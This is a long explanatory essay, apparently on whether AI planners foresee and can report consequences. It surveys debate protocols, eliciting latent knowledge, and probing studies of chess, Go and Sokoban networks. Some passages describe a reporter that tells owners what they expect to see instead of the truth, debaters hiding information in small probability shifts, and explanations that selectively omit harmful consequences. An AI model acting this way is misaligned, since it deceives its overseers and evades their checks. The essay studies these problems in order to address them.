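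*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and the estimator, Bob, gives each a probability of being true. Alice then picks one of these claims for the next round and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She earns a reward only if she gets the direction right, and the reward grows with the size of Bob's error. They repeat this on smaller and smaller claims until a person can judge one directly.

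Suppose Alice divides a false conclusion into ten claims, nine true and one false, and neither debater can tell which is false. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, he will be off by about one percentage point. Because Alice can't find the error either, she gains little from it, and Bob can do well against an obfuscated argument without locating the flaw.

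Their main theorem shows that an honest prover in a debate with d rounds can expect to earn a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly all questions, if she knows the answers to the smaller claims and her argument is stable. Against a suitable estimator, a prover who is right on a fraction f of questions can earn at most f/ρ^(d+1) on average, plus a small error. An honest prover can therefore expect to earn more than one who is right less often, as long as that error is small enough.

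The number ρ measures how strongly small doubts about the parts of an argument can affect its conclusion. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of changing. When two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies do so has ρ = 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. An argument with ten steps that must all be right has ρ = 10. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. With five rounds, that is about a thousand debates for the drug claim and a hundred thousand for the ten-step argument.

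A forced win in chess is nearly the worst case for this method, because a single good defence refutes the claim that the win is forced. If the opponent has 30 replies, all 30 must fail, and ρ is 30 at that point in the argument. Plans that rest on many independent advantages fit the method better. For example, a grandmaster might prefer White's position because White has more space, a safer king and better bishops. That verdict could still be right even if the grandmaster were wrong about one of these advantages.

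The guarantee has other limits. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, because it can't distinguish them from false ones. This is safe, but it leaves some correct plans undefended. The bound on Bob's computation grows exponentially with the number of claims he considers at once, and the proof shows that a good strategy exists for him without giving a practical way to find it. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of its authors found and fixed by changing the definition of stability. The July 2026 version still leaves open how often real arguments are stable.

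### What a short account leaves out

An explanation might win every debate and still be too simple to be accurate. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of AI* (2019) that a full account of a decision by any sufficiently complex system will be too complicated for people to understand, so any account they can understand will leave something out.

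Recording AlphaZero's activations at the end of every main layer, for each position it examined before a single move in the 2017 match, would produce more than a trillion numbers, which someone would still have to interpret.

An explanation could name only the few features of a position that matter. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Pablo Barceló and colleagues, 2020) studies sufficient reasons, which are sets of input features that guarantee a model's output whatever the other features are. For a chess network, a sufficient reason might be a set of squares whose contents ensure that the network favours White no matter what stands elsewhere. The paper shows that finding the smallest sufficient reason for a neural network's output is very hard.

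A reason of at most ten squares exists if there is a set of that size for which the network still favours White however the other squares are filled. Deciding whether such a set exists has the same two layers as a debate with one statement and one reply. Barceló and colleagues proved that for neural networks with several layers the problem is complete for that level of difficulty, which most computer scientists believe to be harder than NP. The problem is easy for a perceptron, which has a single layer. There are about 151 billion ways to choose ten squares out of 64, and a naive search would have to test each choice against an enormous number of boards.

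Few chess players would want such a reason, though. It has to hold even if someone fills the rest of the board with Black queens, so it will probably include most of the board. A teacher's reasons only have to hold in positions that could plausibly arise, and they can have the usual exceptions. They also don't have to be the shortest possible, because a student loses very little if the teacher mentions twelve squares when nine would have been enough.

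Information theory supplies a more general limit. In *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025), Shrisha Rao measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest program that reproduces its behaviour. Rao proves that an explanation significantly simpler than the model must disagree with it on some inputs. This is close to true by definition, since no program shorter than the shortest one can reproduce the model's behaviour. Rao also shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be right near a particular case, which is usually what someone asking about one move wants.

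Program length is also a strange measure of how hard something is to understand. In principle, people could recreate AlphaZero's network exactly from the rules of chess, the training code and a record of the random choices made in training. If a short program generated those choices, this recipe would be far shorter than a list of the network's parameters. It would count as a short and complete explanation in the technical sense, because it reproduces the network's output for every position, but it wouldn't help a chess player understand any of the moves.

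The compression argument is strongest against the claim that a few sentences can completely explain a large system. It is much weaker against the claim that they can explain it usefully, because every explanation leaves things out. The annotator who says that Black's queen is trapped leaves out nearly everything AlphaZero computed. But if the remark correctly predicts that the bishop move would fail once the queen had an escape square, the omissions did no harm in that case. Omissions matter more when the listener can't tell what is missing, as with the music collection in Yudkowsky's burning house example.

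### Good judgement without reasons

Requiring reasons for decisions may also make them worse. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argued this in 2022 using the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program. He compared its network's rating of a position to a feeling learned from a huge number of games, and noted that human experts also rely on such feelings. He argued that a Go master who had to play only the moves that were easiest to justify would become a much weaker player.

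The argument holds only if some of the best moves depend on judgements the player cannot adequately justify, and if having to give reasons affects which move the player chooses. Suppose one move wins 60% of the time but the player can say only that it feels right, while another wins 55% of the time and has a clear justification. A player who must justify every move will choose the second, which lowers the chance of winning by five percentage points.

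The obvious reply is to reject the second premise. The planner can choose its move exactly as before and a separate process can explain it afterwards, so the quality of play doesn't suffer. (Training the planner itself to produce readable work can measurably reduce performance.) But Kulveit's second worry applies to this arrangement too. People who have to justify a hunch may produce a plausible argument that had nothing to do with it. AlphaGo could easily do the same by picking a few lines of play that happened to agree with the network's rating. These might convince a listener while explaining very little about why the network gave that rating.

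According to Kulveit, one sign that this has happened is that the speaker's conclusion barely changes when someone refutes the stated argument. In that case, the argument was a rationalisation. A listener who refutes a weak argument may also wrongly reject the good judgement behind it.

Even if an AI explains a plan only after making it, people who require a persuasive explanation before acting will still reject some good plans that have poor explanations. In a chess game, that loses a few points. When people can try a plan only once, they might reasonably prefer to require a persuasive explanation anyway.

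Kulveit suggested that people should sometimes say openly that a judgement is a hunch, and describe the experience behind it and how often similar hunches have been right. A version of this would work for AlphaZero. If it gives a position a value of 0.5, it predicts that White will score 75% on average from there, counting a draw as half a win. People could check that prediction against thousands of positions with the same value. A good record would be a reason to trust the value, but people couldn't learn from it what White should do next or why.

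Whether a move has an explanation also depends on what counts as one. The philosopher Zack Garrett has applied several leading theories of explanation to the moves of AI Go programs such as AlphaGo and KataGo. He asked whether a program could ever explain its moves in line with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's four principles for explainable AI. Under these principles, a system should give reasons, its users should be able to understand them, the reasons should correctly reflect how it reached its output, and it should identify the limits of its competence. Garrett thinks a Go program is unlikely to meet all four.

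Philosophers disagree about what an explanation must do. Carl Hempel held that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and particular conditions. AlphaZero's moves can be explained in this sense, because its code, its parameters and the position (with any random choices) determine the move, but a chess player learns nothing from the deduction. For James Woodward, to explain an event is to identify what would have made a difference to it, such as an escape square for the queen. Researchers can find such facts by experiment, even if the program can't report them. Philip Kitcher thought that explanations derive many cases from a few patterns. AlphaZero's moves can be explained in this way only if its network relies on patterns that people can learn, and we can't determine whether it does from a philosophical theory.

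This weakens the argument from intuition. Go masters may be unable to justify a move because their judgement rests on countless small impressions with no simpler pattern behind them, or because there is a simpler pattern that nobody has named yet. Only the first would make a short, faithful explanation impossible, and the masters' inability to justify the move doesn't show which is true.

### Rewarding the right report

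Even if the planner represents the important consequences and people could understand them, someone still has to train it to report them. This is again Christiano's problem of inaccessible information.

Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu developed the problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), using the example of a diamond in a vault. An AI protects the diamond by predicting the results of its possible actions, including what the vault's camera will show. The owners add a reporter, a second network that reads the AI's internal activity and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer.

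Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe two kinds of reporter that training could produce. A direct translator finds where the planner represents the diamond and translates that representation into an answer. A human simulator works out what a person who saw the camera footage would believe. Both always answer correctly in training, because in the training cases the diamond is where the owners believe it is.

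Suppose a thief takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the camera lens, and the planner's internal predictions include the theft. The translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe because anyone looking at the footage would think so. The two reporters differ only in cases like this, when the owners most need the truth, and the owners could not have told from the training results which reporter they had.

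The owners could add harder cases to the training, with more cameras and expert inspectors. That would penalise a reporter that predicts what an ordinary viewer believes, but not one that predicts what the inspectors believe. The translator may also be harder to learn, particularly if the planner's concepts don't correspond well to human ones. Rewarding simple reporters could then push training towards the simulator.

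In board games, trainers can check some of a reporter's answers without relying on human annotators. If a reporter attached to AlphaZero has to say whether a queen is trapped, its trainers can search the position for longer and use the result as the correct answer. A reporter that imitates annotators will then be penalized wherever the annotators are wrong. But a reporter might work out the answer from the board without using AlphaZero's internal activity in any meaningful way. It would be right about the queen but could still be wrong about why AlphaZero moved the bishop. For many plans outside games, trainers can't get a better answer than their own belief until the plan has been carried out.

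Work on debate in 2025 and 2026 addresses parts of the problem. In the vault example, an opponent could point to the photograph on the lens, and the owners could check. Debate can expose the simulator whenever there is evidence that a person can check, but it doesn't help when the planner knows something for which no such evidence exists. Prover-estimator debate has the same weakness. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove their guarantee relative to human judgement, which decides the smallest claims. If people make a systematic mistake about those claims, the protocol rewards the mistake. They list this as a remaining problem, along with debaters who hide information in their smaller claims.

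A report can also be accurate and still serve another purpose. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a debater who reports a long series of probabilities. The rules tolerate small errors because the judge can only estimate the true figures. So the debater can shift each report slightly up or down, depending on a hidden fact unrelated to the question, and still win with about the same probability. Each shift is too small to matter alone, but the information they carry together can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Checking for persistent bias across several rounds reduces the amount of hidden information but doesn't eliminate it, and gives the judge more work.

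That example is about numbers, but someone explaining a plan has much more freedom. Holland and colleagues note that debaters can often choose which correct claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. A planner could name three real benefits of a plan and leave out a consequence that would have led its listener to refuse. A reward for true statements would not penalize this explanation. This is a more worrying form of the compression argument, because every short explanation must omit something and the system may have a reason to choose what it omits.

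### Which links are at risk

The argument from size suggests a limit on understanding, because a planner can foresee and print millions of lines, more than any listener could take in. Obfuscated arguments also limit understanding, because a listener may be unable to tell a correct report from a false one. The compression argument suggests a limit on both reporting and understanding, because a report short enough for a listener to understand would leave out some consequences.

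The training-signal argument concerns only reporting. Even if the system has foreseen a consequence and people would understand it if told, training might not lead the system to tell them. The argument from intuition also applies to reporting, since the network may represent a consequence that it can't put into words. But it is the only one of the four arguments that gives a reason to doubt that the system foresees the consequence at all, because a network might rate a move highly without representing any consequence that makes the move good. Better rewards or more patient listeners would not help in that case, because the network would have no foreseen consequence to report.

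## Experiments that read plans from inside game-playing networks

To test whether a network like AlphaZero's represents a consequence such as the trapped queen, researchers usually use a probe, a small model trained to read one chosen piece of information from the network's internal activity.

To train a probe for the trapped queen, someone could collect 100,000 chess positions and have a program label each one by whether Black's queen has a safe square to go to. They would run every position through the network, record the activations at the end of one layer, and fit a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum predicts the label. They would then test the probe on positions they hadn't used to fit it. If it predicts those labels well, the layer contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The weights also form a concept vector, a direction in the layer's activations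 that represents a trapped queen.

A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't represent the idea or use it. The board contains enough information to tell whether the queen is trapped, so a powerful enough probe could compute the answer itself. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and check that the probes do worse on the raw board or on a network with random settings. A probe can also detect something that merely accompanies the idea. If most of the trapped queens in the sample stood next to their own king, the probe could score well by reading the king's position. A network may also represent the idea without that information affecting its move.

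Intervention is a stronger test. Researchers can keep the board the same, rather than shifting a pawn to give the queen an escape, and change the network activity that they think represents the trapped queen. They can then check whether the network still favours the bishop move.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues, who included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, probed AlphaZero for a wide range of human chess concepts. Some came from Stockfish 8, which has separate functions to score material, mobility, king safety, threats and so on. The team wrote another 116, including forks, pins and pawn structure. They drew positions from 100,000 recorded human games and, for most concepts, trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions. They repeated this for every layer and at many stages of a million-step training run.

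For concepts with a numerical score, r² measures a probe's accuracy. It is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. For Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, r² passed 0.75 after ten layers once the network had trained for 64,000 steps. This is a surprisingly close match, given that AlphaZero had learned from neither Stockfish nor human games. Many concepts started to become readable at around 32,000 steps, when the network was also coming to prefer standard opening moves.

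In the result most relevant to planning, a probe could read from the network whether the opponent was threatening immediate checkmate, and the probe's accuracy rose from layer to layer. McGrath and colleagues concluded that the network looks at least one move ahead before any search begins.

In the 12 positions where the probe most overestimated Stockfish's evaluation of White's position, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such a capture because Stockfish's search will account for it. AlphaZero's network apparently includes the capture in its assessment, so the probe's errors may also be evidence that the network predicts consequences.

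Before seeing the other results, Kramnik studied random samples of 100 games between versions of the program from different stages of training. He thought that the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 mainly because it judged the value of pieces better. He thought it had improved at king safety in unbalanced positions by 64,000 steps, and at judging which attacks would succeed by 128,000. This fits a separate analysis in which material was the first concept to help predict AlphaZero's value output, followed later by king safety and mobility. The agreement makes it more likely that these concepts matter to the program's play, but the evidence is about whole versions of AlphaZero and can't show why one of them made a particular move.

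He also suggested that AlphaZero learns tactics before positional play. A follow-up test supported this only slightly. The 64,000-step version was stronger than the 32,000-step version by 365 Elo points in sharp openings and 343 in quiet ones.

McGrath and colleagues cautioned that their probes measured only correlation, and that no value of r² definitely shows a concept is present. Low scores are ambiguous too, because the training penalised probes for using many activations. A probe for queen captures might therefore cover only the squares where queens are most often taken.

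They saw that intervention would help but thought it would be hard to do cleanly. If a queen is pinned to its king, for example, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check, so one concept can't change without the other. Researchers can avoid this by changing the activations directly, but this may push the network into a state that never occurs in play and make its output meaningless.

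### Concepts that fade in deeper layers

Some concepts were easiest to read partway through AlphaZero's network. The probe for threats did best in an early layer and much worse in later ones. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (NeurIPS 2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues found a broader decline in another chess network, which has 18 layers and plays at grandmaster level without search. They probed it for six ideas from chess strategy, including knight outposts and control of the centre. Their best method was right about 80–85% of the time in early layers, but typically only 50–65% of the time by layer 15, which is not much better than guessing.

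They concluded that the deeper layers, which make the network strong, "drift toward alien representations". That may be right, but there are simpler explanations, and McGrath and colleagues suggested two for AlphaZero. A later layer may discard information that earlier layers have already used, or may store it in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. The last layers also have to produce a move, so it isn't surprising that they represent the position less well.

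Lomasov and colleagues also tested their probes on 240 expert-labelled positions from Chess960, a version of chess that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. The accuracy of a probe trained on ordinary chess fell from 84% to 72% for knight outposts. They took the drop as evidence that the network relies on memorised patterns. But because the probe was itself trained on ordinary chess, it may be responsible for some of the drop.

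The last layer may be the wrong place to look when trying to build an explanation from a network's activity.

### Future moves in Leela's network

Knowing that a queen can be captured requires very little look-ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for longer plans in Leela Chess Zero, an open reimplementation of AlphaZero. They studied its network without the search, so any look-ahead had to happen inside the network. The network is a 15-layer transformer, the type used in language models, with a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

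A strong player can handle many positions without calculating, so Jenner and colleagues needed positions in which general principles weren't enough. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each with a single winning move. They dropped the ones that a weaker version of Leela could solve. They also dropped the ones that Leela itself got wrong, since it might not represent the right line in those. About 22,500 remained. In one of them, White puts a knight on g6, a Black pawn has to take it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. They count each side's moves separately, so the rook move is the third.

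If the network has found this line, something in it should represent h4 as important before White moves. To test this, the researchers made a small change to the board that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then used activation patching, which meant running Leela on both boards and copying the activations for one square, at one layer, from the altered board into the run on the original board. If the copied activations matter, Leela becomes less likely to choose the winning move.

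At layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching other squares had much less effect, except for the square the researchers had altered and the square where the first move lands. Even the most influential of the remaining 61 squares, chosen separately for each puzzle, reduced the log odds by an average of only 0.55, enough to lower a probability of 50% to about 37%.

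Jenner and colleagues also found a way the future move could affect the present one. In a transformer, components called attention heads carry information between positions, which here are squares on the board. One head in layer 12 often carried information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Setting that one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, reduced the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

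Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. The researchers blocked these heads from moving information out of the third move's square, which should stop the network from computing what the piece could do from there. In 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions, the log odds of the winning move dropped by at least 1.5. This comes close to intervening on a consequence, since it affects what the future move would achieve as well as where it lands.

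Finally, the researchers trained a probe to read the third move, which Leela makes after its opponent replies. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for probes trained on a copy of the network with random weights. In these puzzles, then, the network represents this later move and uses that information to choose its current one. The 92% figure applies only to puzzles that Leela solves. It does not show how often the network looks ahead in an ordinary game, or whether it compares several lines of play.

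### Planning or recognising patterns

Soon after the paper appeared, a critic argued that Leela might have learned patterns that span several moves without learning to calculate. A player who has seen hundreds of knight sacrifices followed by a rook mate may recognise the beginning of one and know which squares matter. Patching those squares would disrupt that recognition just as it would disrupt a calculation.

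The critic's test used Leela's other output, the value, which estimates its chance of winning. If the network chooses a move because it has foreseen checkmate, the value should be close to a certain win. The critic collected 1,895 composed chess problems with just one winning move, and Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of them. In the checkmate problems it solved, the value averaged only about a 40% chance of winning, however long the mate took, compared with about 30% in the ones it failed. Leela also solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, while we would expect the opposite from a player who calculates.

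One of the paper's authors replied that many of these problems were probably too hard for Leela, and that it had found natural-looking moves without calculating why they won. The 2024 experiments left out puzzles that a weaker network could solve, to exclude such lucky guesses. The same author thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength. The critic accepted that his results were consistent with a mixture of pattern recognition and occasional look-ahead.

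These views are closer than the argument made them seem. The composed problems pose a difficulty for anyone hoping to explain every good move, because Leela can choose a winning move while its value output doesn't indicate a win. In such a case, Leela may not have foreseen a checkmate to report, even though a commentator could easily supply one.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025), a follow-up, looked for longer lines in the same network. Patching the fifth move's square also affected the network's choice of first move in most types of puzzle. A probe recovered some information about the seventh move, but with low accuracy, and Cruz thinks seven moves is near the network's limit. White exchanged the trapped queen on h7 about 28 moves (counting both players' moves) after AlphaZero's bishop went to g5. If AlphaZero's network has a similar limit,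 either its search found that exchange or the network rated the position highly without representing the exchange.

Cruz also tested whether the network considers more than one line. In 609 puzzles, Leela gave roughly equal probabilities to two good first moves. Disrupting the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. So the network contains an alternative plan that affects its choice, and an explanation of the choice would have to mention that plan. Still, Cruz could not determine whether the network was planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

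Whether the network calculated the rook's arrival on h4 or matched a memorised pattern may matter less for explanation than for theories of how networks work. A reporting tool can read the rook's arrival in either case. The difference would matter more in unfamiliar positions, where a memorised pattern is more likely to be wrong.

### Solutions that the network finds but does not play

A network may find a winning line and still choose a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They switched off what the later layers add and passed the result to the part of the network that outputs moves. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the network would have chosen the winning move if stopped at an intermediate layer, but the complete network chose another. About 46% of these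 puzzles ended in checkmate.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on these failures and still found look-ahead. A probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles the network solved, and interfering with the third move's square still reduced the probability of the winning move. Later layers had overridden the solution. Most of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network played a quiet move instead.

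This suggested that the late layers made the network play too cautiously. To test this, the researchers changed the activity at layer 13 by adding a direction that made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the changed network solved another 519 but failed 129 that it had solved before.

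The evidence that something overrides the solution is stronger than the evidence that caution is the cause. The same change also solved about a third of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had previously solved, so it did more than release solutions that the network already had. Puzzles often reward bold moves, and a push towards attacking play might help for that reason alone. (Random changes helped much less, so the direction did matter.)

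This failure isn't a result of what the training formula rewards. When Sandmann and colleagues ran these puzzles through the search used in training, the winning move got 93% of the visits on average, so training on the puzzles would have pushed the network towards the right answer. The full program also finds the move if it searches for long enough.

The result suggests that knowing what a network foresees may not be enough to explain its choice. A tool that read the sacrifice and checkmate from Leela's middle layers would correctly describe a line the network had represented, but it would be wrong to present that line as the reason for the quiet move. It would also have to report what overrode the line, and Sandmann and colleagues say they can't yet describe precisely how the network overrides it.

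### Plans read from a Sokoban player

Researchers have seen much more of a plan in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes through a small warehouse onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned Sokoban by trial and error. The network has an internal memory, which it updates several times before every step. Unlike AlphaZero, it has no separate search and no program that supplies the result of each move.

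The researchers trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next be pushed off it. The possible predictions were up, down, left, right and never. Each probe used only the 32 activations for that square in one layer, and did far better than a probe given only the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, they usually formed connected routes from the boxes to their targets.

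The researchers could also watch the plan develop. The network extended routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once. In some levels it first planned a short route, then replaced it with a longer one when the first turned out to be blocked. When they made the player wait five steps before moving, the plan better predicted what the player would eventually do.

To test whether the network followed the plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route to the same goal. The network normally took the short one. They added the vector for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added a vector to the first square of the long route, pointing along that route. They counted a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

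| Route altered | Success, by layer | Success with random vectors, by layer |
|---|---|---|
| The player's own route | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The route of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

In many cases a new route appeared in both the network's plan and its behaviour. This is much better evidence that the network uses the plan to choose its moves than a probe's accuracy alone. If the arrows had only been a by-product of some other process that chose the moves, rewriting them would not have made the player take a different route and solve the puzzle.

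In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the plan in a similar network without training any probes. The network's memory has 96 channels, each holding one number per square. Some of them represent a direction of travel. For example, a high number on a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will be pushed right. Some channels hold moves for later, so the network can store a second box's route through a square that the first box has yet to cross.

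Researchers identified 59 channels that carry the plan. Clearing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by about 58%, compared with about 10% for the other 37 channels.

Taufeeque and colleagues also described how the network builds a route. Particular sets of weights extend a path by one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along the path and erase its last few steps, so that another route can take over. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but the researchers used this description to get it to solve a 40 by 40 level by making the path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong.

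These studies come closest to reading an explanation from a planner. They can recover the intended route, and sometimes they can show that the network abandoned another route because a wall blocked it. But Sokoban makes this unusually easy, because its plans are movements across a grid, the network's memory has the same layout as the grid, and no opponent interferes. Nobody has shown that a plan to restrict an opponent's queen for fourteen moves would be as easy to read in a chess network.

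### What has to be added to a readout

In all of these experiments, people supplied the words to describe the plans. Bush and colleagues chose in advance to look for the directions boxes would move. Jenner and colleagues' probe returned two squares, and only someone who knew chess could describe them as a rook delivering mate. These methods therefore share a weakness with Baier and Kaisers' summaries of search trees, which counted only the outcomes that someone had listed. Other researchers have extracted concepts from AlphaZero without naming them first, and some have looked for plans inside language models, which can at least produce words themselves.

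It is also hard to know when a readout is complete. Taufeeque and colleagues could find no clear meaning for 21 of the 96 channels in their Sokoban network. An r² of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variation in Stockfish's evaluation unexplained, and even a perfect score would show only that the network contained that evaluation, when it might contain other information too. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is missing, so someone who relied on a list of successful probes could easily miss the plan's most important consequence.

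### A danger that KataGo did not foresee

Even very strong programs fail to predict some consequences, and a probe can't find a prediction that the network never made. KataGo is an open Go program that learned mainly by playing itself, as AlphaZero did, and is far stronger than any human. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit its mistakes. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well in general.

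The adversarial program's most effective trick was to let KataGo form a ring around some of the program's stones, then surround and capture the ring. KataGo typically didn't recognise the danger until it was too late to save those stones. Human experts learned to win the same way without a computer's help.

In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences against this weakness in Go programs: training on positions built to contain the trick, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some of these stopped known attacks, but none withstood attackers newly trained to beat them. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring.

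A tool that faithfully reported KataGo's predictions during one of these games would have described a doomed group as safe. The report could still help someone who knew the trick, by showing that KataGo had failed to detect it. Anyone else would get an accurate account of the plan with no warning that it was about to fail.

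## Studies of people learning from superhuman players

Researchers who probe game-playing networks mostly look for ideas that people already have. AlphaZero's best moves may depend on ideas that nobody has had, and extracting those ideas from the network would help only if people could learn them. Chess players had spent decades trying to learn from machines that outplayed them before anyone tested whether people could learn such ideas from AlphaZero.

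### Perfect play without reasons

An endgame database covers every position with a particular small set of pieces, and records who wins and in how many moves. A program builds it backwards from checkmate. It marks every position in which the losing side is already mated, then every position from which the winner can move to one of those. It then marks every position in which all of the loser's moves lead to a marked position, and repeats the last two steps until it finds no new positions. A player using the finished table can play perfectly, but the table contains no explanation for a move beyond the number of moves it takes to win, such as 24 for one move and 27 for another.

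In the late 1970s Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, built a database for the queen against rook ending, which textbooks treated as a routine win for the queen. The American grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win it against the database's perfect defence. His starting position could be won in 31 moves with perfect play, but he failed to win within the 50 moves that the rules allow. After studying the ending for a couple of weeks, he tried again and captured the rook on the 50th move.

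In a later experiment with the same ending, a program chose its moves from the database using rules of thumb about what people find difficult. Its human opponents made larger errors on average than they did against an ordinary database program. A teacher needs to know what people will fail to see as well as the right move in every position, and these are evidently different kinds of knowledge.

Donald Michie, an AI researcher in Edinburgh, argued in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (1982) that a machine's knowledge should be intelligible to its users as well as accurate and efficient to deliver. He used the term "human window" for the range of forms in which people can use knowledge, which is limited by how much they can memorise and how fast they can calculate. A database requires almost no calculation, but it is far too large to memorise. Five pieces can stand on a chessboard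 in up to 64⁵, or about a billion, ways, and someone who read one entry a second would need 34 years (about four if symmetry removed seven entries in eight). A program that knows only the rules and searches needs almost no memory but far more calculation than a person can do. The rule for winning at nim is well inside the window. AlphaZero is outside it on both counts, because its network is too large to memorise and its search is too large to repeat by hand.

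In the 1980s, John Roycroft, a British specialist in endgame studies, tried to use another of Thompson's databases to master the ending of two bishops against a knight. Since 1851, players had believed that the defender could often draw by placing the king and knight near a corner. The database showed that the bishops generally win, though it can take them 66 moves. Roycroft had expert knowledge and could look up the right move in any position, but he only partly mastered the ending. To play it well, a person needs intermediate aims, such as getting the king to the right place before the bishops drive the knight away, and the database doesn't contain any.

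People can sometimes work out such aims for themselves. In three books published between 1992 and 1995, the English grandmaster John Nunn worked through more than twenty database endings. He turned much of what he found into advice that a player could use, supplying the explanations himself because the database gave only the facts.

### Finding ideas that human games lack

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that human players lack and teach them to people. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps to solve some task and contains nothing irrelevant. Like the researchers who had probed AlphaZero for known human concepts, they looked for concept vectors, but they didn't choose the concepts in advance.

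They started from the search tree. For a given position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and another line that it had examined and rated lower. They ran the positions in both lines through the network and recorded the activations at one layer. If the preferred line is better because it has more of something, such as active pieces, then a vector for that thing should give each position in the preferred line a score at least as high as the matching position in the worse line. With v for the vector, and z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ for the activations at step t of the better and worse lines, the method solves this problem:

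minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights in v. Keeping it small sets most of the weights to zero, which is how the method tries to exclude anything irrelevant. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality points the other way. (A vector of zeros satisfies all of these inequalities, so a working version has to make the preferred line win by some margin.)

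Each added comparison rules out some vectors that fit the earlier ones by accident. Suppose a layer has only two activations and the margin is 1. At the first step, the preferred line is ahead by 4 on the first activation and by 2 on the second. The smallest vector that fits has a weight of 0.25 on the first activation and 0 on the second. At the next step, the preferred line is behind by 1 on the first activation and ahead by 2 on the second, so the old vector fails. The smallest vector that fits both steps has a weight of 0 on the first activation and 0.5 on the second.

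Schut and colleagues therefore also compared the preferred line with worse lines that branched off later. But for a line of 20 positions this gives only about 300 inequalities, and the layers they searched have 16,384 activations each. Some vector with that many weights will nearly always satisfy them all, so finding one is very weak evidence that it stands for an idea.

Schut and colleagues chose two late layers by comparing how many independent directions the activations covered in AlphaZero's games and in grandmasters' games. In layer 19, the activations covered 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters' games, although the raw positions from AlphaZero's games were no more varied. They take the difference as evidence that AlphaZero has knowledge that human players lack. It might also arise because the network learned from AlphaZero's own games, so its activations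 vary more on positions of that kind.

The researchers looked for ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, because these were likely to be complex. They used positions in which two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves, and then applied two filters.

The first filter tested whether a weaker network could learn each candidate concept from examples. For each concept, the researchers collected positions in which the same vector separated AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero's network that chose the same best move as the finished network in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student to match the finished network on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. For the concepts they show, 50 passes through a small set of examples brought the student to a level that ordinary self-play would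 have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps to reach. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

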